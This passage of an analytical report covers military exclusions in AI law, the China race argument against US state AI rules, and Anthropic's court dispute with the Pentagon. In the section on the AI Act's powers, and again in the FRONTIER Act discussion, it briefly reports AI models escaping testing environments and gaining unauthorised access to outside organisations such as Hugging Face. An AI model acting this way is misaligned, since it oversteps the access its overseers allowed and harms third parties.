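The exclusion may instead have been necessary to pass any civilian law. This is plausible because the Council adopts laws like the AI Act by qualified majority, and four or more states can block one if they represent over 35% of the EU's population. France and the eight governments that backed it represent more than 40%, so they could have blocked the Act, although the published minutes record no threat to do so.

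This explanation fits the armed forces best. The Commission left them out of its first draft, presumably because it saw no prospect of regulating them and doubted that it had the power to. The explanation is less convincing for national security, which the Commission and Parliament had both been willing to include. Governments won that exclusion through bargaining, and a narrower clause like ECNL's might have been possible.

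The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope. Unlike most international texts on AI, it is a binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign.

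The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence in almost the same words that the organisation's founding statute of 1949 uses to exclude it from the organisation's work. The negotiators inherited this limit from a statute that predates AI, so military demand for AI cannot explain it.

The convention treats national security differently. A state "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. A December 2023 draft would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests, according to Constantino and van der Linden, but the final text omits the word "essential". As with the EU AI Act, governments gained the most freedom on national security, where the likely users are intelligence services and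 police forces.

### The United Nations and the AI summits

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI also covers only systems "in the non-military domain". The United States drafted the resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024.

A second resolution, in August 2025, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the same "non-military domain". The panel summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI, while the dialogue lets governments compare policies. Neither can issue binding rules, but the dialogue includes countries that other forums leave out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states belonged to none of the seven most important international initiatives on AI.

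Leaving out the military kept the great powers' support in 2024 but not afterwards, which suggests that military secrecy is not the main obstacle to agreement. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American delegation objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. Because the panel had no military remit, the Trump administration's hostility to international regulation explains the vote better than the Pentagon's needs do. A government might still worry that a study of civilian models would reveal something about their military potential, but the United States did not make that argument.

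The separate tracks also reflect how the debates on civilian and military AI developed. Chesterman observes that specialists in the two fields have largely worked in separate communities, and that the military debate produced the first efforts at global regulation, with campaigners organising from about 2009. Talks on autonomous weapons were already under way elsewhere when diplomats began writing texts on civilian AI.

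The AI summits have no formal scope clause, but they have mostly treated weapons as something that criminals and terrorists might build:

- The declaration from Bletchley Park in November 2023, which 28 countries including China and the United States endorsed, dealt with the misuse of frontier models in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It did not discuss their use by armed forces.
- At Seoul in May 2024, ministers named a model's ability to help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons as a severe risk. They did not address what the same model might do for a state.
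- The Paris summit of February 2025 came closest to the subject. A smaller group of countries signed a separate declaration there on human control over weapons that use AI.
- The Delhi summit of February 2026 had seven working groups, on subjects such as jobs, science and access to computing. None covered the armed forces.

The summits also became less concerned with limits of any kind. The Paris meeting replaced "AI safety" with "AI action" in its title, and Chesterman reports that many attendees found it more like a trade show. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign its main statement. US Vice President JD Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation, mainly on economic and ideological grounds. The British government said that the text did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". It wanted the text to cover security more fully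 and was not seeking to exempt its army from the rules. The United States and China both endorsed the Delhi declaration, which contained few demanding commitments.

### Civilian rules that reach the armed forces

A military exclusion does not fully protect the armed forces from civilian law either. Deborah Cheverton (2025) argues this in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Cheverton calls carve-outs "porous" when the technology is dual-use and identifies three ways civilian rules can still affect the armed forces.

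One way civilian rules can affect military AI is through the market. An army that buys commercial AI can only choose from what companies build, and companies build for their civilian customers. If the EU makes a certain kind of general-purpose model expensive to offer, European armies may have fewer to choose from, even though the law exempts their own use. Limits on police surveillance could have a similar effect by shrinking the market for tools that intelligence services also buy.

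Civilian law can also affect military AI through the courts. The laws of war govern operations, but a judge's interpretation of civilian law could decide who is liable when a military system causes harm away from the battlefield. Civilian rules can create other difficulties and risks for militaries. Cheverton's examples include privacy laws that make it harder for allies to share data, and public registers of AI models, which could reveal to an enemy which model a classified system uses.

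Cheverton's paper mostly predicts these effects rather than measuring them. PrimerAI, a company that sells AI to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored it. But the market argument does not depend on the sponsor, because it follows from the small share of the labs' revenue that comes from defence. CNAS's *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) had also reached a similar conclusion the year before.

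Under Recital 24, companies that serve both armies and police forces can sell every customer a single product that complies with the Act. This is cheaper than building at least two versions, one of them compliant, as Verfassungsblog expects them to do. They need a second version only if the army wants something that civilian law forbids or makes difficult.

Cheverton advises defence ministries to align their technical standards with civilian ones and to adopt civilian tools for assessing risk, because this would save money and make commercial products easier to use. She also urges them, and companies that sell dual-use products, to put their case to the people who write civilian rules. If they follow this advice, military interests may influence future civilian laws despite the exclusion, because defence ministries would have a reason to lobby over rules that do not formally apply to them.

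### The Act's powers in late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The first test of this power involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have military customers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

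OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of December 6, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

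The Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. An internal research model played the largest part in OpenAI's case, which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that a lab uses but never releases. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

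Neither company appears to have cited its defence work to resist the AI Office. Press accounts of the dispute mention only the research exemption, but this is limited evidence because the companies' replies are confidential and the AI Office has had its powers for only four months. A defence argument would be difficult to win because both companies sell their models to the European public, so they could not claim that those models serve an exclusively military purpose. They might have more success withholding particular documents, for instance by telling the AI Office that a test result was classified in the United States.

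## The China argument against US state AI laws

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so most American AI rules come from the states. Several AI companies and the Trump administration want a federal law that would preempt, or override, many of those rules. One of their main justifications, the race argument, is that state rules help China by holding back American developers.

By December 2026, the race argument had not persuaded Congress to override any state AI law. Supporters of preemption used it repeatedly, but they talked more about economic leadership than about military needs.

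### OpenAI's offer to the White House

In early 2025, the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan and received more than 8,700 responses, according to TechTarget. OpenAI (2025) put federal preemption of state AI laws first among its proposals. In a letter dated March 13, Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, included "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" among China's advantages in AI. The company reasoned that states can enforce their laws more easily against American firms than against Chinese ones, so heavy compliance duties could "hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security".

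OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing their models. These companies would also receive classified information about threats and an easier route to national-security contracts. OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state law. It named only one state measure, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had already vetoed.

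OpenAI thus wanted defence work as one of the benefits of the arrangement, which is different from the Pentagon asking for relief from state laws. The company also cited China in arguing for the right to train its models on copyrighted material, which it said Chinese developers would do regardless. OpenAI may sincerely worry about China, but the same worry also helps it argue for several commercial requests.

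Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Just Security found that preemption was a common theme across the submissions, along with energy and export controls. Technology executives had been promoting the idea of an AI race for some time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, used a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

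*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, explains why this language is effective. Once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, they start to see an ordinary policy choice with several reasonable answers as a question of survival. But a company can believe in the race without wanting to abolish state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported strict limits on chip sales to China and publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered next.

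### The moratorium and the defence bill

That moratorium, part of a large budget bill called the "One Big Beautiful Bill", would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort and argued that state regulation would hinder market growth (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Cruz has also warned that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

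State attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected to the moratorium. Hawley, a Republican, had introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut AI ties with China. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed. The moratorium was also unusually easy to oppose because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, it would have blocked most state AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

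Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence authorisation act. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were seeking support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the bill. President Trump endorsed the idea online the next day. He began with investment and economic growth, complained about "Woke AI", and then warned that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

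Congress often adds unrelated measures to the defence act, so attaching the proposal to it is weak evidence of military need. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defence, and pointed to the technology industry's growing spending on lobbying. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill".

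Some conservatives rejected the China argument on its own terms. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argued that the United States will lose to China if people don't trust American AI enough to use it, and that Congress should pass federal standards before it considers overriding the states. The final defence act left out preemption of state AI laws.

### From lawsuits to compulsory audits

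Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that described the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

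On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the proposal "light on protection". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a statement that federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The executive order could not repeal a state law, and neither could these two documents.

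Colorado weakened its 2024 act, which was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

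Colorado's rewrite of its AI act is the best evidence that the federal campaign has weakened regulation, but the China argument may have contributed little to the change. Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump's order, after businesses complained about its cost. The state might have rewritten it without federal pressure. The act also dealt mostly with matters such as hiring and housing, which have no obvious connection to military demand.

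The deal proposed in Congress changed on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state laws for three years while imposing federal duties on frontier developers. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

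| Proposal | State rules it would block | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most rules that limit AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years (five in a later version) | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, and independent audits of large developers every six months |
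| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, with ongoing outside assessment of the largest developers and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a dangerous model |

The sponsors used both US leadership and national security as arguments for federal oversight. Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan spoke of the threats AI itself poses to national security. When the sponsors introduced the July bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. She said innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Rep. Jay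 Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

Preemption still drew opposition from people who take the security risks seriously. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and senior Pentagon official who now leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". The legal institute LawAI considered the June draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments.

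### Do state laws slow AI companies?

The China argument is that state laws slow civilian AI companies, that slower companies weaken the armed forces, and that states should therefore not regulate AI. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

OpenAI's main figure to support the claim that state laws slow companies was the 781 AI bills proposed in the states by early March 2025. But most bills never become law, and the number proposed does not measure delay. In its submission, OpenAI said only that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements and "may" hinder competitiveness.

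The state laws that apply most directly to frontier AI development are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. They mainly require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and disclose serious safety incidents. SB 315 also requires outside audits. Developers can publish a model's report on the day they release the model, so the reporting requirement imposes no waiting period.

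The fines are small for the leading labs. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes, and its revenue kept growing fast after California's law, SB 53, took effect in January. Revenue might have grown faster without the law, but there is no sign that the law slowed it much.

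Other state laws could burden AI companies more. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many do not clearly separate developing a model from using it. A rule about chatbots, for example, might force a company to change how it trains the underlying model. Small companies with few lawyers also find it harder to comply with rules that differ by state. These burdens are plausible, but OpenAI's chapter on preemption contains no estimate of them.

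The two federal bills also make it harder to argue that the duties in the state frontier laws would cause the US to lose its lead to China. Both bills would keep most of those duties and add a system of licensed auditors. A single federal law would save companies some duplication, such as reporting an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but it would not help if the duties themselves were ruinous.

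### Would slower companies weaken the armed forces?

The Pentagon rents most of its AI from civilian companies, so if a state law delayed a new model by six months, the military would probably get it later too.

The federal government's own decisions, such as its long security vetting of Anthropic and later exclusion of the company, have so far caused clearer delays than state laws have. A state law would have to cause a long delay to matter as much. OpenAI's chapter on preemption names no military project that a state law has slowed.

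State legislators have also made exceptions for defence work. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security. Colorado's original act exempted most work under Pentagon contracts, except on systems used for decisions about jobs or housing. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusion for lawful federal activity, but a lab that sells to the armed forces would still have duties for its frontier models.

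Some disclosure duties may still affect defence suppliers, because a lab that reports a security failure in its civilian model might reveal a weakness in the version an army uses. That is a reason to keep some reports confidential, as the June draft would have done for safety incidents, but not to drop rules on deepfakes or hiring software, which have little to do with military strength.

### Would it follow that states should not regulate?

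Even if state laws slowed AI companies enough to harm the armed forces, Congress could respond without blocking those laws completely. For example, it could exempt military versions of AI systems or set common reporting deadlines.

A better argument for federal control of some rules is that federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons that state regulators generally lack, so they can better judge whether a model would help an attacker. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Congress might start with national-security risks, but concludes that it probably doesn't need to override all state AI laws for now.

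This reasoning supports replacing a limited set of state rules with federal ones, but not the 2025 moratorium, which offered no replacement. OpenAI's plan falls between the two, because companies that volunteered for federal testing would have been protected from state law, and states could not have opted out. Testing under Trump's June 2026 order on new models is also voluntary, but the order leaves state laws in place.

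### Does talk of China change public opinion?

Politicians might use the race argument because they expect voters to agree with it, and many Americans accept its premise that US leadership in AI matters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults that June, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

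But when polls ask people to choose between AI rules and faster development or a lead over China, most choose the rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) found that 80% of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.

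Preemption is even less popular. In a YouGov poll from November 2025, 57% opposed adding it to the defence act and 19% supported it (Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025)). Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed and 25% in favour. The poll sampled 1,000 voters (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). The institute campaigns against preemption.

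The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), another advocacy group's poll, gave 1,007 likely voters more choices. It found that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them act until Congress does, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% said the federal government should lead on AI regulation. Many people seem to want federal rules without a ban on state rules in the meantime.

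None of these polls can show whether hearing about China changes anyone's mind, because that requires a comparison. Three other studies come closer:

- America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. The poll had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers simply because the question signalled what the pollster had in mind.
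- GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a randomised experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. A message urging investment to stay ahead of China did little to change opinions. A warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military AI spending by 27%. However, everyone read that an arms race was beginning, including the control group, and nobody had to give an opinion on civilian regulation.
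- Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. People chose the safety-focused option over the innovation-focused one by 12 percentage points. The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace or policing. This suggests that a military setting does not make people less cautious, but the researchers did not test an appeal to China or ask people to relax civilian rules for the sake of the armed forces.

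None of these studies can establish whether the race argument reduces support for civilian AI rules. A better experiment would show a randomly chosen group an argument about China or military need, show the rest nothing, and ask everyone the same question about a civilian law. It would be worth running because the New Majority poll found a 14-point shift, and an effect that large could matter in a close vote.

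### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. AI was rarely the leading issue in the campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of the race argument. But Democrats mostly opposed the earlier attempts at preemption, and they will control what Congress does next on the issue.

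On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", meaning that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, but the act would override weaker ones. This would address Carson's complaint that the June draft put a ceiling on what states could do. It would also remove much of what the companies hoped to gain, because a developer might still face different rules in different states. Courts or officials would have to decide which state laws are more protective.

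Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter regulation. If Trump vetoed a bill that set minimum federal standards, he would leave in place the patchwork of state laws that he has said would let China catch up.

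## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. The designation means the US has found that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar the supplier from contracts. Officials have typically reserved it for foreign adversaries, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

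Two federal courts have since reached opposite results because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. One designation is no longer in force, but the other still was in late November. Unless a higher court or Congress intervenes, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's refusal to allow certain uses of its model as a security risk.

### The two limits

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In late 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove every remaining restriction. Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

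Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. The company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in them, given the harm a mistake could cause, so the objection might lapse as models improve. Better models would not remove its objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

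Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

The Pentagon held that law and elected government should set the limits on military AI, and it wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic objected to. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who should set the limits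 on military use.

The Pentagon has a good argument about accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has any say over a company's terms of service. The Pentagon also worried that a commander in the middle of an operation would have little time to wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits.

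Anthropic replied that declining to sell something is different from vetoing a military decision, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. That argument works well when another supplier is ready, but none was in February 2026. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

### From deadline to designation

Hegseth ended the February 24 meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Treating Claude as too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with treating it as too valuable to lose, though less so if the Pentagon feared depending on a supplier it could not control.

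Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

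Michael gave the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo he signed on March 2. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked these questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

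On March 4, Anthropic received two letters, each invoking a different law (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to a memo obtained by CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

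### Two laws and two courts

On March 9, Anthropic sued in a federal trial court in San Francisco and in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. It could not combine the cases because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit the sole power to review designations under the newer law. A supplier has 60 days to petition that court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

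| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | San Francisco trial court | D.C. Circuit |
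| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Judgment | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin's March 26 injunction in San Francisco also suspended Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

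The D.C. Circuit's April 8 order did not finally decide whether the second designation was legal. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

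Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May 19 hearing questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) instead emphasized the government's difficulties, including a judge's remark that there was no evidence of "maliciousness". The judges eventually split 2–1, which was consistent with both accounts.

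Lin based her August judgment on the word "adversary" and the covert acts listed in the older law. She reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once it was deployed, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

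On September 3, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported. Judge Lin had ruled on only one of the two designations, and the D.C. Circuit had left the other in place, so the announcement did not defy Lin's ruling.

Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld that other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions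 for ever.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. The majority's reading is so broad that every commercial lab "manipulates" its models, since they all train them to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from the other labs in refusing to sign the Pentagon's clause.

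### Where the courts really disagree

Both judgments can stand because the two laws differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the courts disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. majority accepted that the company's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

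This disagreement about motive matters more for commercial regulation than the meaning of "manipulate" does. If the D.C. majority is right, a lab that sells to the Pentagon can campaign for strict AI laws as long as it accepts the Pentagon's terms. If Lin is right, a lab can lose its government business just for public criticism, so labs with useful things to tell legislators have a reason to keep quiet.

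Lin's finding fits the breadth of the original sanctions better. Military need can explain why the Pentagon wanted full use of a model in its command systems, but it doesn't easily explain why the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated civilian work. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance", which suggests that ideology and personal anger widened a dispute that began over military use.

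The D.C. majority's view is more convincing when applied to the narrower exclusion, the one from the Pentagon's own systems. The Pentagon had begun demanding that Anthropic drop its restrictions months before the dispute became public, and Hegseth had made "any lawful use" a general rule in January, so a supplier that refused without speaking publicly might well have lost its contracts too. It is harder to say whether that supplier would also have received a label meant for foreign spies.

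On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They warned that "no other court can revisit" the decision, although the Supreme Court still could.

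The court had not decided on the request for a rehearing by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three successes are little evidence of how often such requests fail, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing.

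### How much each side needed the other

Anthropic's products stayed in wartime use after the government called the company a threat. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools then supporting operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon could have had a real security concern and still withdrawn gradually, since removing software in the middle of a war is itself dangerous. The slow withdrawal also shows how hard it would have been for the Pentagon to switch suppliers.

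The 180 days that Davies allowed ended at the start of September. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael also said that users of the Maven targeting platform preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the fight against Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge of its replacements.

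Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can send work elsewhere when one sets limits. This reduces its need to punish that supplier, but it also makes any one lab's limits less effective.

On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, according to memos that Breaking Defense (2026) obtained. The removal deadline was almost a month before the department-wide one. The laboratory reportedly reversed its instruction in August, but the department's ban remained, and Michael's September statement explicitly included the defence industry.

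Meanwhile, intelligence officials wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On April 7, the company announced that it would share its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The model later helped prompt government testing of frontier AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17.

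Ferreira (2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*) relayed another outlet's report that by June the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the Mythos 5 model after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

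Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. The Pentagon could answer that specialists using a hacking tool can tolerate a refusal that would be disastrous in a command system. That distinction is reasonable, but it better supports restricting Claude in particular systems than excluding Anthropic from all of them. The D.C. majority accepted the wider exclusion because examining every use by every contractor would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

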